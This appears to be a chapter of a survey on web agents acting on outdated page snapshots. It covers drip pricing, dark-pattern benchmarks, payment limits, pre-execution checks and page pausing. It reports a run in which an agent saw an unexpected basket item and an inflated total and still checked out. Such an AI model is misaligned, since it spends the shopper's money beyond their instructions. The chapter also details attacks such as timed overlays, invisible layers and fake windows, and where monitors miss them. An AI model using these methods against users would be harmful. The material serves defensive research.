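Keeping track of snapshots doesn't by itself prevent an agent from acting on an outdated view of a page. *Nexus* (2026), a paper on software for running agents across different devices, describes an experiment in which a hosted agent controlled Chrome while an outside program changed a selection on the page. The software rejected an action if it was based on a snapshot that a newer one had replaced. But if the page had changed and nobody had taken a new snapshot, the software still treated the old one as current. Although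 the researchers made only two attempts per condition, the result follows directly from how the software works. It can compare snapshots with each other but has no record of what happened after the last one.

There is still little research on this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review from July 2026, placed only two papers in its category for TOCTOU faults, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one by Jiang and colleagues. That category left out the work by Xu and by Qian and colleagues, so the count was already too low. No later study reruns DynWeb's fourteen cases. Chen and Wang come closest, with controlled tasks that include a displaced button, an expiring authenticator code and a trading signal that reverses.

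Su and colleagues did not test a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so their results don't show the fault rates of the strongest late-2026 agents. However, the delay in the swatch game falls between the two averages that Xu measured with Claude Opus 4.6 in the spring.

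## Fees and prices that appear or change late

Many sites advertise a partial price and add compulsory fees later in the purchase, a practice called drip pricing. An agent that checks the price on the first page but not on the last will pay too much, even if every snapshot is accurate and nothing on the page changes before it clicks. An agent can also overspend because the price changes between the snapshot and the click. The total may still be updating when the software captures the page, or the seller may raise the price while the model is choosing an action. These problems need different remedies, even though they look the same on a card statement.

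### One ticket, three ways to overspend

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy a concert ticket for no more than $200, fees included. The ticket ends up costing $180 plus $34 in fees, or $214 in total. The agent can get there in three ways:

- A fee appears at a later step. The search page lists the ticket at $180. The checkout page adds $34 and shows a total of $214, which stays on screen until the agent clicks "Pay".
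- The total updates after the capture. The checkout page first shows $196, which is the ticket plus a $16 service fee. The software captures the page, and an $18 delivery charge loads a second later.
- The price changes while the agent decides. The ticket costs $160, and the checkout page correctly shows $194 with all fees included. The seller then raises the ticket to $180.

The outcome depends on which figure the agent compares with the limit:

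| What the agent checks | Figure it compares with $200 | What the shopper pays |
|---|---|---|
| The first price only | $180 | $214 |
| The final total | $214 | Nothing, because the agent stops |
| The final total, before the delivery charge loads | $196 | $214 |
| The final total, before the seller raises the price | $194 | $214 |

In the first row, the agent's last snapshot included the $214 total, so a faster model or more frequent snapshots would not have helped. The agent only had to compare that total with the shopper's limit. An agent that does this can also go back and look for a cheaper seat. The seat would have to be listed at $166 or less if the fees are always $34, or at about $168 or less if they are a percentage of the price.

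The cases in the last two rows occur only when there is a snapshot gap. A better waiting rule might have caught the delivery charge, since the software captured the page while it was still loading. Waiting would not have helped with the seller's price rise, because the $194 total was complete and correct when the software captured it. DynWeb includes a similar case, in which the price of a plane ticket rose before the click.

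The price the shopper pays also depends on the shop's server. Some ticket sites hold a price for several minutes once a ticket is in the basket, so a change by the seller doesn't affect that order. Others may apply the new price before the page shows it, in which case even a snapshot taken immediately before the click would show the old price of $194.

### The StubHub experiment

The best evidence on how people respond to fees that appear late in a purchase comes from StubHub, a US website for reselling event tickets. In *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2020, published in *Marketing Science* in 2021), Blake, Moshary and colleagues analysed an experiment that the company ran on several million visitors in August 2015.

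Since January 2014, StubHub had shown full prices upfront. For the experiment, it randomly assigned half of its US visitors to see prices without fees until the checkout page. The other half continued to see full prices. The fee was 15% of the ticket price, plus delivery where it applied, and both groups paid the same total for the same ticket.

| Measure | Late-fee group compared with full-price group |
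|---|---|
| Spending per visitor over the experiment | 20.6% higher |
| Chance of buying at least once | 14.1% higher |
| Spending among people who bought | 5.4% higher |
| Chance of selecting a ticket from the list | 18.7% higher |
| Chance of buying after reaching checkout | 44.6% lower |

The last row shows that many people did notice the fee. In the late-fee group, 18.5% of those who reached checkout bought, compared with 33.4% in the full-price group. The two groups were no longer alike by checkout, because most of the people in the full-price group who were put off by the total had already left.

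The late-fee group still bought more because many more of its members reached checkout. They were 18.7% more likely to open a ticket's details, but that alone could not make up for the buyers lost at checkout. Together, the figures imply that they were also roughly 70% more likely to continue from the details to the checkout page.

People in the late-fee group also chose more expensive tickets. The tickets they first selected cost almost 19% more on average than those first selected in the full-price group. By the time of purchase the difference had shrunk to just under 7%, so some people had switched to a cheaper ticket or left without buying. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to people buying more expensive seats.

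People who see an unexpected total may still pay because they feel they would be losing a ticket they had already chosen, or because they don't want to search again. Searching again took effort because the list still showed prices without fees. People in the late-fee group went back to other listings more often and were more likely to do so several times.

Experience with the site helped only a little. When fees appeared late, spending was 21.5% higher among first-time visitors and 15.1% higher among people who had visited at least ten times, a difference within the margin of error. The effect on the chance of buying was 15.3% for first-time visitors and 10.2% for frequent visitors, which is stronger evidence that frequent visitors were less affected. The researchers counted visits by browser cookies, which many people delete, so some of the "first-time" visitors had probably used the site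 before.

An earlier StubHub experiment gave similar results. In 2012, the company showed full prices from the start for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches, chosen at random, and revealed fees late in the purchase for the rest. People were about 12% less likely to buy tickets when they saw the full price from the start, although with so few matches the result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

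Showing a fee late does not always increase sales. Blake and colleagues describe a study by Dertwinkel-Kalt and others of more than 34,000 online customers of a German cinema, which hid a surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people started a purchase but more also abandoned it, and the two effects cancelled out, possibly because the surcharge was small compared with the effort of choosing a different film. The StubHub results show that the two effects do not always cancel out.

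Watching the page continuously did not protect the StubHub buyers from fees shown late. The full total was on the checkout page before they paid, and nothing flashed past or moved under the pointer. The experiment doesn't show how many buyers made a mistake, because none had told StubHub a spending limit and some were no doubt happy to pay. Buyers who were shown the fees late were even slightly less likely than the others to stop using the site over the next year.

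Like a person, an agent at the same checkout page can see the total and has to reconsider an earlier choice. The agent could have an advantage, because ordinary software can compare $214 with $200 every time and doesn't tire of searching.

### Late fees and added items

Tests of agents usually group late fees with a related trick, which is adding something to the basket that the shopper did not ask for. Deceptive Design's *Sneaking*, a chapter by the designer Harry Brignull, gives an example of each:

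- Hidden costs: StubHub offered a ticket at $310. After the buyer had entered a name, phone number, email address and postal address, the price was $401.13, an increase of 29%.
- Sneaking into the basket: in 2015, the UK shop Sports Direct added a magazine and mug for £1 to an order for a pair of walking boots priced at £184.99.

A shopper can remove the magazine and still buy the boots at the advertised price. They can't remove a compulsory fee, so they have to accept it, choose something cheaper or give up. An agent might be good at removing unwanted items but still fail to abandon a purchase when the total exceeds the limit, because the shopper asked it to finish the order and stopping at the last page can look like failure.

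Added items don't require a snapshot gap either. The magazine was listed in the basket, where a snapshot would have captured it.

### DECEPTICON

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks, each containing one dark pattern. The set has 600 generated tasks on websites built for the purpose and 100 tasks from saved copies of real sites. Its "sneaking" category, with 90 generated tasks and 45 real ones, covers items added automatically, extras selected in advance and fees revealed at checkout. The paper does not score these fees separately.

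An agent failed a task if it triggered the dark pattern, even if it also bought the right product. For instance, if the instruction was to buy a bouquet and the agent's order included a vase that the site had added, the dark pattern had succeeded. On the generated sneaking tasks, the failure rates were:

| Agent or group | Caught by sneaking |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Magnitude | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% |
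| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.8% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% |
| People | 54.5% |
| o3 with Browser Use | 50.0% |

Across all six kinds of dark pattern in the generated tasks, people failed 31.0% of the time and the agents 59.6–78.5%. People did worst on sneaking, so their advantage over the agents was much smaller there than overall, and one agent did slightly better than people.

The human result on sneaking tasks, 54.5%, is less precise than its reported standard error of 2.0 percentage points implies. Cuvin and colleagues recruited 200 people online, told them nothing about dark patterns and collected 600 attempts at the generated tasks. The reported standard error matches a calculation based on all 600 attempts, but only about 90 to 100 of those can have been sneaking tasks, which would make it about 5 points. With that correction, neither o3 nor GPT-5 clearly differs from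 people on sneaking, while the other four agents still do worse. The participants were also making test purchases, at just under two minutes each, and might have looked more carefully at a bill they had to pay themselves.

The dark patterns almost certainly caused the failures. Every agent succeeded at least 98.7% of the time on copies of the generated tasks without dark patterns, and none took the unwanted action.

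However, the tasks probably contain few compulsory fees like the $34 in the ticket example, because Cuvin and colleagues required every dark pattern to be avoidable without abandoning the task. An added vase meets that requirement, but a fee that applies to every ticket meets it only if a cheaper ticket would still satisfy the instruction.

Some agents noticed the problem and carried on. In one recorded run, an agent buying a gaming headset stand wrote in its reasoning that the basket contained an item called "Packaging" and that the total of $928.20 was higher than expected. It then proceeded to checkout, although its instructions had warned it about items added to the basket and charges disclosed late. Another snapshot would not have changed this outcome, because the agent had already read the relevant lines.

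Describing common dark patterns in the instructions lowered four agents' average failure rate across all categories from about 75% to 63%. Naming the particular kind of pattern on the page lowered it to 46%, but the researchers supplied the correct kind each time. When they tested whether models could find the patterns themselves, the models correctly identified one at some point in 63–73% of tasks. Both kinds of warning helped most with false urgency and claims about other shoppers, and less with sneaking.

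### The IEEE Security and Privacy study

In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy), Ersoy, Lee and colleagues tested six agents on a shop, a news site, a music service and a health portal, all built for the study. When a site contained one dark pattern, the agents fell for it 41.1% of the time on average. They fell for sneaking 33.9% of the time.

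The sneaking score covers two patterns. The shop adds a warranty to the basket without telling the user, and a news site advertises an article as free and then asks the reader to sign up for a trial. Neither is a compulsory fee added at checkout, so the study provides no direct evidence about the ticket example.

The average also hides large differences between agents:

| Agent | Caught by sneaking |
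|---|---|
| Skyvern | 74.1% |
| BrowserUse | 59.3% |
| DoBrowser | 48.1% |
| WebArena | 11.1% |
| Agent-E | 3.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 0.0% |

An agent can score low here without being careful, because the researchers counted the warranty as successful only if the agent left it in the basket and clicked the checkout button. An agent that got lost before checkout could not be caught. Even with no dark patterns present, WebArena and VisualWebArena completed only 30.8% of tasks. Ersoy and colleagues reviewed recordings of 50 runs in which the weaker agents failed the task but avoided the dark pattern. In most of them, the agent got stuck or stopped before reaching it.

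The same effect may partly explain why larger versions of one model were caught by traps more often than smaller ones in DECEPTICON. The smallest version completed 11.7% of tasks and the largest 38.6%, so the largest probably reached more of the pages with traps. As agents get better at reaching checkout, more of them could overpay because of late fees, unless they also get better at checking the total.

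Ersoy and colleagues added warnings to the instructions in two scenarios, one of which involved the warranty. The most specific warnings gave exact steps, such as removing the warranty before checkout, and cut the rate at which agents fell for the patterns by about 32%, to 43.0%. These results combine the warranty with other patterns, so they don't show how well the warranty warning worked by itself.

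The study by Ersoy and colleagues had no human participants, so DECEPTICON is the only one of the two with a human comparison. The conference's reviewers listed the lack of participants as a concern, and the researchers replied that differences in design ruled out a direct comparison with earlier studies of people.

Neither study varied whether a fee or item appeared before or after the agent's snapshot, so we can't tell from the results how much a snapshot gap adds to overspending. A test could keep the total at $214 and change only when the $34 appears: on the first page, at checkout, or just after the agent captures the checkout page. The difference between the first two conditions would measure how much overspending comes from failing to recheck the total, and the difference between the last two would measure how much the gap adds. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier,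 so newer ones may check totals more reliably.

### Rules that require the full price at the start

If the ticket's first listing already shows $214, an agent that checks only the first price will reject it. Laws that require sellers to list full prices can therefore protect both people and agents that fail to recheck the price.

Such laws can change what a shopper sees on Airbnb. In June 2021, according to Deceptive Design, its US site showed an apartment in Mexico City at $87 a night, and the next page added service fees and taxes that raised the cost by 35%. Australian users did not see these late charges because their regulator forbade the practice, and Airbnb had dropped it in Europe in 2019 after pressure from the Norwegian and European authorities.

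In the United States, regulators have also used general consumer law against fees that appear late. According to Deceptive Design, the attorney general of Washington, D.C. sued StubHub in August 2024, accusing it of misleading buyers with hidden fees. A more specific rule from the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, took effect in May 2025. It requires anyone who advertises a price for live-event tickets or short-term lodging to show the total, including compulsory fees, more prominently than any partial price.

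The federal rule leaves three gaps that matter to an agent:

- It covers only tickets and lodging. A shop selling kettles is outside it, although state laws may apply. California's, in force since July 2024, covers most consumer goods and services.
- Sellers may leave taxes and delivery charges out of the advertised total, as long as they disclose them before the buyer agrees to pay. If $18 of the $34 in the example were tax and delivery, the site could advertise the ticket at $196. An agent that checked only that price would still spend $214.
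- It governs how sellers present a price, not how long they have to keep it. A seller can still raise the ticket from $160 to $180 while the agent is deciding.

The UK rules cover a wider range of products. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025, a business that advertises a product's price must include all unavoidable fees and taxes in it. If the business can't reasonably calculate a charge in advance, it must explain how it will do so, and show that explanation as prominently as the price. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

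Under the UK rules, a delivery charge that depends on the address or the size of the order can still appear late. An agent would then have to read the explanation and calculate the charge itself, or wait for the checkout page. The total also excludes optional extras, though UK law restricts adding them by default. As in the US, the seller may still change the price from one moment to the next.

### Payments tied to an amount

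Another approach is to limit the payment instead of the advertised price. When an agent fills in a card number on an ordinary checkout page, the card company receives a request for, say, $214 and cannot know that the shopper set a $200 limit. Two protocols published in September 2025 pass on such limits.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digitally signed records called mandates. In its first version, when the shopper is present, the shop signs a basket that lists the exact items and price, and the shopper signs to approve it. If anyone alters the price afterwards, the signatures no longer match the order. When the shopper is absent, the agent works from a mandate the shopper signed in advance, which can include conditions such as a maximum price.

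The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, gives the shop a payment token instead of the shopper's card details. In the protocol's first published version, the token has a maximum amount and an expiry time, and works only for one shop and one checkout session. The shop's server also sends the agent the current total each time the order changes, so the agent doesn't have to read it from a page that may still be loading.

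Both protocols are new, and later versions may set these limits differently. How much protection they give depends on the amount that the payment is tied to. It could be the shopper's limit or the total that the agent last saw:

| What happens | Total the agent saw | Amount charged | Payment limited to $200 | Payment limited to the total seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores a fee at checkout | $214 | $214 | Refused | Goes through |
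| A delivery charge loads after the capture | $196 | $214 | Refused | Refused |
| The seller raises the ticket by $20 | $194 | $214 | Refused | Refused |
| The seller raises the ticket by $5 | $194 | $199 | Goes through | Refused |

A $200 payment limit stops all the overspending in the original example, including the case where the agent never rechecked the total. It does not stop the seller from charging $5 more than the agent agreed to, because the new total is still within the limit. A limit set at the total the agent saw prevents that, but fails when the agent accepts a total that is too high. Setting the limit at the lower of the two amounts would block all four payments.

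Asking the shopper to approve the final basket should catch the first case, since $214 is more than $200. But the StubHub buyers also saw the full amount before paying, and many continued. Showing the shopper's original limit next to the new total on the approval screen would make the difference harder to overlook.

A spending limit also doesn't ensure that the agent buys the right thing. If the site replaces a front-row seat with one at the back for the same price, a payment tied only to an amount still goes through. A signed basket that identified the seat would reveal the change. Neither safeguard would stop the agent from buying an unwanted £1 magazine that it saw in the basket and left there, as long as the total stayed within the spending limit.

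These protections work only where the shop supports the protocol. On other sites, the agent fills in a payment form made for people. Some card issuers offer virtual card numbers with a spending limit, which can block a $214 charge on these sites, but the shopper has to set the limit before the agent starts.

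## Checking the page again before the click, or holding it still

A spending limit can block an overpriced order, but it can't stop a click that opens an advertisement or picks the wrong seat at an acceptable price. To prevent those errors, the agent's software can run a pre-execution check, which compares the page with the earlier snapshot just before sending the action. It can also pause the page while the model decides, so that less changes. Researchers have tested pre-execution checks against scheduled page changes and deliberate attacks, with good results. There is much less evidence on pausing, although working software already does it.

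### Recording changes while the model decides

Jiang and colleagues built a check that records changes as they happen. It works in four steps:

1. When the software takes a snapshot, it starts two monitors that browsers already provide. MutationObserver records elements that scripts add or remove, changes to text, and changes to selected attributes, such as a link's address or whether a button is disabled. ResizeObserver records changes in the size of visible elements.
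2. The model chooses an action while the page keeps running.
3. Just before sending the action, the software reads the record.
4. If the record is empty, the software sends the action. If it contains any change, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

The check ignores cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour, to reduce needless stops. It makes no extra call to the model, and it added less than 0.05 seconds to each step on all 14 test pages.

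The researchers tested the check on OpenAI's sample agent, which attempted each of the 14 DynWeb cases ten times. A case counted as a failure if the page change misled the agent even once. The agent failed all 14 cases without the check and none with it. The warning in the agent's instructions had failed because it gave the model no new information about the page. The researchers expect the check to work with other agents but did not try it on the remaining nine.

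The check leaves about 0.13 seconds between the last reading of the record and the click, because the software sends them as two separate commands. The model's planning took around 10 seconds, so the check shortened the time in which a change could go unnoticed by a factor of about 77.

### Stopping an action is not finishing the task

The fall from 100% to 0% shows that the check stopped wrong actions, but not that the agent completed any task. The page changed before the click in every test case, so a program that refused to click at all would also have scored 0%. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the agent completed its task or how many harmless actions the check stopped.

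On some pages, this check could prevent the agent from ever finishing. Yahoo Finance updates Apple's share price every few seconds during trading hours, so if the model needs ten seconds to choose an action, the price will have changed each time the check runs. A visible countdown on a CAPTCHA page changes the text every second, so the check would cancel a correct answer even with plenty of time left. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other changing parts of a page can cause needless stops.

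Each stop also leaves a person to deal with the problem. A shopper using an agent may be doing something else and take minutes to respond to the alert, by which time the page may have changed again. The software could take a new snapshot and ask the model to start over, but on a page that changes every second it would never get to click.

### Comparing two pictures of the screen

Xu's check does not depend on the browser, so it can also detect windows that belong to other programs. The software takes a second screenshot just before the click and applies three tests in order:

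| Test | What it compares | When it stops the action |
|---|---|---|
| Click area | A square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target | The similarity score falls below 0.92, where 1 means identical |
| Rest of the screen | Every pixel outside that square | More than 0.2% of the pixels change noticeably in brightness |
| Window list | The titles of open windows | A new window has a word such as "alert" or "security" in its title |

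Together the tests take less than 0.1 seconds. Xu decided against asking a model to compare the screenshots, because that would add about five seconds to every action. The page could also change again during those five seconds.

Xu ran 180 trials with the check on, using Claude Opus 4.6 and the visible attacks described earlier. Of these, 135 used false messages and 45 placed a false window over the button. The check stopped the action in all 180. The click-area test caught every false window and 30 of the 45 full-screen messages. The second test caught the other 15 and all 90 smaller messages.

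When the page changed invisibly, the check failed in 44 of 45 trials, and the click sent the form to the attacker. In the remaining trial, the check stopped the click because an unrelated browser animation had changed 0.4% of the screen.

Xu ran 30 trials without an attack to measure false alarms, and the check stopped none of them. Thirty trials are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a true rate of almost 10% could still produce that result. The stop caused by the animation was in effect a false alarm, since Xu says the same thing would happen without an attack. Counting it gives one false alarm in 75 trials. That count is too small for a reliable estimate, but at that rate, a task with 40 actions would have about a 42% chance of at least one needless stop.

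Ordinary websites would probably trigger more false alarms than Xu's clean Linux desktop. A common web advertisement measures 300 by 250 pixels, or 3.6% of a 1,920 by 1,080 screen, so one that changes its picture between the two screenshots can easily exceed the 0.2% limit. Xu recommends adjusting the limits for each desktop environment, using about 30 trials without attacks.

The same limits can miss a price rise from $500 to $700, which matters to a shopper but changes only one digit. A digit in ordinary text covers fewer than 200 pixels, while the second test needs about 4,100 to change. Even if the price were right beside the button, the digit would fill less than 1% of the click-area square, so the similarity score would probably stay above 0.92. Xu did not test price changes.

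The two designs also differ when something appears and then disappears before the click. In one of Xu's trials with Qwen3.6-plus, the model took 35.2 seconds to act, but the full-screen message had closed itself after 30 seconds. Xu counts this as a miss, although no message was left to intercept the click. A record of every change would include such a message, and Jiang and colleagues' rule would cancel the action. Comparing two pictures avoids that false alarm, but if the message contained a discount code, neither method would pass the code to the model.

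### What the monitors can report

Both papers make claims that don't match what the underlying tools are designed to report. ResizeObserver, for example, reports changes in an element's size. Jiang and colleagues say it can detect an overlay that covers a button, because the overlay changes the boxes of the elements beneath it, but an overlay floating above the page normally leaves those elements as they were. ResizeObserver also doesn't report a button that moves without changing size, such as one that a banner pushes down.

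The check can still detect both cases if a script inserts the overlay or banner, because MutationObserver records the new element. This probably explains much of the success on DynWeb's interface cases. Movement without an insertion is harder to detect. For example, a carousel can slide by changing only its style, and Jiang and colleagues don't name style among the attributes. Their check still stopped the wrong clicks on the eBay and Amazon carousels, perhaps because those carousels also update labels or other attributes as they turn.

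MutationObserver has limits of its own:

- It does not report text or charts that a script draws on a canvas, an area of the page that works like a blank picture.
- It does not report a new value that a script puts in a form field, unless the script also changes the page's underlying text or attributes. Jiang and colleagues include form values among the changes they expect to detect.
- It can't see inside a frame that belongs to another site. Many advertisements and payment forms are in such frames, and Jiang and colleagues monitor only frames from the same site.

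ResizeObserver also reports the size of each visible element once when monitoring begins. The software has to discard these first reports, or the record will never be empty, but the published algorithm doesn't include this step. Without it, the software would refuse every action and still score 0% on DynWeb, so a completion rate would be a useful test of the implementation as well as the idea.

Xu's explanation of the window-list test is also doubtful. The attacker created the false window in advance and hid it, and Xu says the test missed it because it was already on the list. But Linux window managers normally drop a window hidden this way from the list, so it should have counted as new when it reappeared. Its title may have contained none of the listed words, or the click-area test may have stopped the action first.

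Xu also says that the second test would have missed the false window, because the window lay inside the click-area square. But Xu's own coordinates put about 7,200 of the window's pixels (0.35% of the screen) outside the square, so the second test might have caught it too. These errors don't change the result that the three tests together stopped every visible attack, but they make it less clear which tests are necessary.

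### Checks built into the click

A check leaves less room for change when it runs inside the browser as part of the click. Playwright originally checked before a click that the intended element would receive it. GitLink's *Commit Graph*, which contains a copy of the project's change history, describes a later version that makes this check during the click:

1. Before the click, Playwright adds a listener at the top level of the page.
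2. When the click arrives, the listener compares the element that the browser has chosen to receive it with the intended one.
3. After the click, Playwright removes the listener.

One of Playwright's tests requires the library to block every event of a click when the target is wrong. The listener runs after the browser has chosen the target, so the button can't move between the check and that choice. The check should also stop a click that lands on an invisible layer, as in Xu's third attack, because the browser would choose the layer as the target instead of the button. But like Playwright's other checks, it does not cover coordinate clicks or the price beside the button.

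Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has a similar check in its code for agents. Comments in the code describe comparing the live page with the last snapshot immediately before an action, in a single step so that the browser's state cannot change in between. Chromium's code for web pages also compares the target it finds with the one in the last snapshot. However, the default check approves every action (Chromium, 2025), so developers have to write their own for each type of action. The code shows that a check can run much closer to the click than Jiang and colleagues managed from outside the browser, but not how often the check works.

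### How much a shorter gap helps

If relevant changes happen at random, at an average rate of λ per second, the chance of at least one during a gap of Δ seconds is:

1 − exp(−λΔ)

The formula comes from dividing the gap into n very short pieces. The chance of no change in one piece is about 1 − λΔ/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is about (1 − λΔ/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches exp(−λΔ), so the chance of at least one change is 1 − exp(−λΔ).

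Nobody has measured a typical rate of relevant page changes, so suppose one happens every 20 seconds on average (λ = 0.05 per second).

| Gap | Chance of a relevant change |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds, the planning time in Jiang and colleagues' example | 39% |
| 6.51 seconds, the mean gap that Xu measured | 28% |
| 0.13 seconds, the gap left after the check | 0.65% |

The check greatly reduces the risk for a single click, but the remaining risk adds up. Over 40 clicks, the chance that at least one change falls in a 0.13-second gap is about 23%.

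By the same formula, with a ten-second gap, the check would stop about 39% of actions, or roughly 16 out of 40, even if it never gave a false alarm. If the model started again after each stop, it would need an average of 1.65 attempts per action, which is slow but workable on such a page. If a relevant change happened every two seconds on average, it would need about 150 attempts per action.

Real changes are often less random than the formula assumes. Pages change more just after they load and after a click, and carousels move on a fixed schedule.

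Jiang and colleagues calculate the best chance an attacker can get by changing the page on a timer. Suppose the model's planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds, and the check leaves a gap of w seconds before the click. If the gap is shorter than that range, a well-timed change lands in it with probability w/(b − a). They estimated planning time at 10 to 15 seconds, so a gap of 0.13 seconds gives a probability of 0.13/5, or 2.6%.

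In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the attack succeeded about a tenth as often as the model predicts. It worked in 2 of 1,000 trials when the page changed 13 seconds after the snapshot, and in 3 of 1,000 when the change came at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds. The researchers say that real delays don't follow the model exactly, but they don't explain why the difference is so large.

An agent with more consistent timing would be easier to attack. On the simple checkout page where Xu measured a mean gap of 4.06 seconds, the standard deviation was only 0.52 seconds. If those delays followed a bell curve, a well-timed change would land in a 0.13-second window about 10% of the time. An attacker can also try many agents. At a success rate of 0.2%, 1,000 visits would produce about two successes.

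Instead of using a timer, an attacker's script could respond to signals that a page can receive just before a click, such as the pointer moving onto a button. The script would then not have to guess when the click will come. The timed trials did not test this. Checking inside the browser as the click arrives defends against such attacks better than checking slightly earlier from outside.

### Pausing the page between actions

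Browsers offer no standard way for an agent to freeze a page, but Chrome has an experimental one. Chrome DevTools documents a command that replaces a page's normal clock with virtual time, which a controlling program can manage. The program can choose one of three policies:

- Advance: when the page has nothing to do immediately, the clock may jump to its next scheduled task.
- Pause: the clock does not move.
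- Pause while loading: the clock does not move while the page is waiting for files or data that it has requested.

The program can also set a time budget. For example, it could let the page run for 500 virtual milliseconds after a click and then stop the clock. A message set to disappear after three seconds would still have two and a half seconds left, however long the model took to respond.

Agent Browser Protocol, a modified version of Chromium, makes pausing part of every step. According to its guide, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *agent-browser-protocol*, each step consists of input, a wait for the page to settle, a screenshot and a pause. By default, the browser first waits 150 milliseconds, tracks network requests for up to 1,000 milliseconds, and waits another 350 milliseconds after network activity ends. In *Show HN*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the developer, theredsix,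 says that processor use falls to almost nothing during the pause and that a script can also trigger the pause.

Pausing the page makes coordinate clicks safer, because a button stays where the screenshot showed it. It also reduces missed messages. If the three waits happen one after another, the page runs for at most 1.5 seconds between screenshots, so a message displayed for two seconds would appear in at least one screenshot, even if the model took a minute for each decision.

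The page still needs enough time to load before the browser pauses it. If search results take four seconds to arrive, a browser that pauses the page after 1.5 seconds may capture it unfinished.

The available test scores do not show how much pausing helps, because they also depend on the model and the rest of the software. In the Hacker News thread, a commenter quotes the project's claim of 90.5% on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on websites, with Claude Opus 4.6 choosing the actions. The commenter then asks how the same model scores with an ordinary browser. A ranking by Browser Use lists the same combination at 86% and Browser Use's own competing product at 97%. Agent Browser Protocol has a setting that turns pausing off, so running the same model on the same tasks with and without pausing would measure its effect directly.

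### What continues while the page is paused

Pausing a page stops its scripts and timers, but the shop's server keeps running. Other customers can still buy the last ticket, the seller can raise the price, and a login code can expire.

Pausing the display can even make these changes harder to notice. Suppose a page shows a countdown for a login code that expires in 20 seconds, and the agent needs three steps of ten seconds each to submit it. If pausing also stops the clock that the countdown uses, each step takes at most 1.5 seconds of the page's time, so the countdown still shows more than 15 seconds when the agent submits the code. By then, 30 seconds have passed on the server, and it rejects the code. On a running page, the agent's second snapshot would have shown only 10 seconds left.

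Pausing a page can also hide a price change. If a shop's page asks the server for the latest price every five seconds, pausing the page stops those requests. A pre-execution check on a running page might have detected the increase from $500 to $700, but with the page paused, both the snapshot and the live page show $500, so the check finds no difference. An agent buying something whose price changes often should let the page refresh and check the total before the final click.

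Tests on artificial pages could make pausing the page look more effective than it is. If a test page's own script raises the ticket price after a few seconds, pausing the script prevents the increase, but a real seller's price would still rise while the page was paused.

Pausing a browser does not stop other programs on the desktop, so another program's window could still cover the button, as in Xu's second attack. An agent that controls the mouse through the operating system would still need to compare screenshots or otherwise confirm which window will receive the click.

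### Attaching a condition to the action

Jiang and colleagues propose two browser features that would be more selective than stopping after any change or pausing everything. The first is a limited freeze, in which the browser would briefly stop scripts from changing the area around the target, moving it or placing anything over it, while the rest of the page kept running. A freeze during the last 0.13 seconds would close the remaining gap without holding up the page while the model decides. But it would not help if the price had changed before the freeze began, so the software would still need to check the page first.

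The second proposal is to send the action with a condition. The browser would test the condition and perform the action as one operation. If the condition no longer held, the browser would return an error, and the agent would take a new snapshot and choose again. Jiang and colleagues suggest conditions based on the target's identity, its position, or a short digital fingerprint of the relevant parts of the DOM.

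The choice of condition determines which changes stop the action. For the ticket with a $600 limit, the options might work as follows:

| Condition sent with the click on "Buy" | Price rises to $700 | Price falls to $480 | An advertisement changes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole page is unchanged | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| The button is the same | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through |
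| The button is the same and the price is still $500 | Stops | Stops | Goes through |
| The button is the same and the price is at most $600 | Stops | Goes through | Goes through |

The last condition follows the shopper's instruction most closely. It would avoid the problem with countdowns, because the countdown text is not part of the condition. But the model would have to identify the correct price on the page and include every requirement that matters. If it left out the delivery date, the purchase would go through even if delivery had moved from Tuesday to Thursday.

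A condition tested in the browser can only cover what the page contains. To protect against a price that has changed on the server, the condition has to reach the server with the order. Web servers already have a general method for this, in which a program sends the version number of the record it last read and the server makes a change only if that version is still current. A shop could use the same method for orders, or accept a maximum price as the payment protocols described earlier do. The server would then compare the price and accept the order in one operation, so the price could not change between the check and the purchase.

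## Correcting an action while it is being prepared

A pre-execution check can stop an outdated click, but the agent then has to choose again, and the page may change again before it does. Chen and Wang instead had the software monitor the screen while the model worked and correct the action before sending it. They built a controller called Chronotope to make the corrections and a set of test tasks called ChronotopeGym to find out when this approach helps.

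### Five tasks and three conditions

ChronotopeGym records when each of the four events described earlier happens, from the change on the page to the arrival of the action. In each task, a different kind of change can make a correct choice wrong:

| Task | What the agent has to do | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearing Notification | Click a temporary button | The button disappears |
| Moving Balloon | Click a balloon | The balloon drifts or jumps |
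| Expiring Authenticator Code | Type the four-digit code on the screen | A new code replaces it |
| Displaced Button | Click "Continue" | A banner pushes the button down |
| Reversing Trading Signal | Buy, sell or wait, according to a fixed rule | A buy signal becomes a sell signal |

The researchers run the tasks under three conditions:

- Paused: the task stands still until the agent acts.
- Replay: the agent receives the same changing observations as in a live run, at the same times, but any action that was right for the first observation still counts.
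- Live: the task keeps changing, and the action has to be right when the application receives it.

If an agent does worse in Replay than in Paused, the changing pictures are confusing it. If it does worse in Live than in Replay, the cause must be that the task moved on, because the observations were the same in both. Agents have to pass the Paused version before the timed tests, so an agent that can't find the balloon at all isn't counted as a timing failure.

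The late click described earlier, in which Qwen3.8-27B took 5.3 seconds to respond to a four-second notification, came from the Live version of Disappearing Notification. On Moving Balloon, the same model's success fell from 100% in Paused and Replay to 0% in Live, although the click arrived before the deadline. The balloon drifted at 8 pixels per second, or about 42 pixels in 5.3 seconds, so the click landed where the balloon had been.

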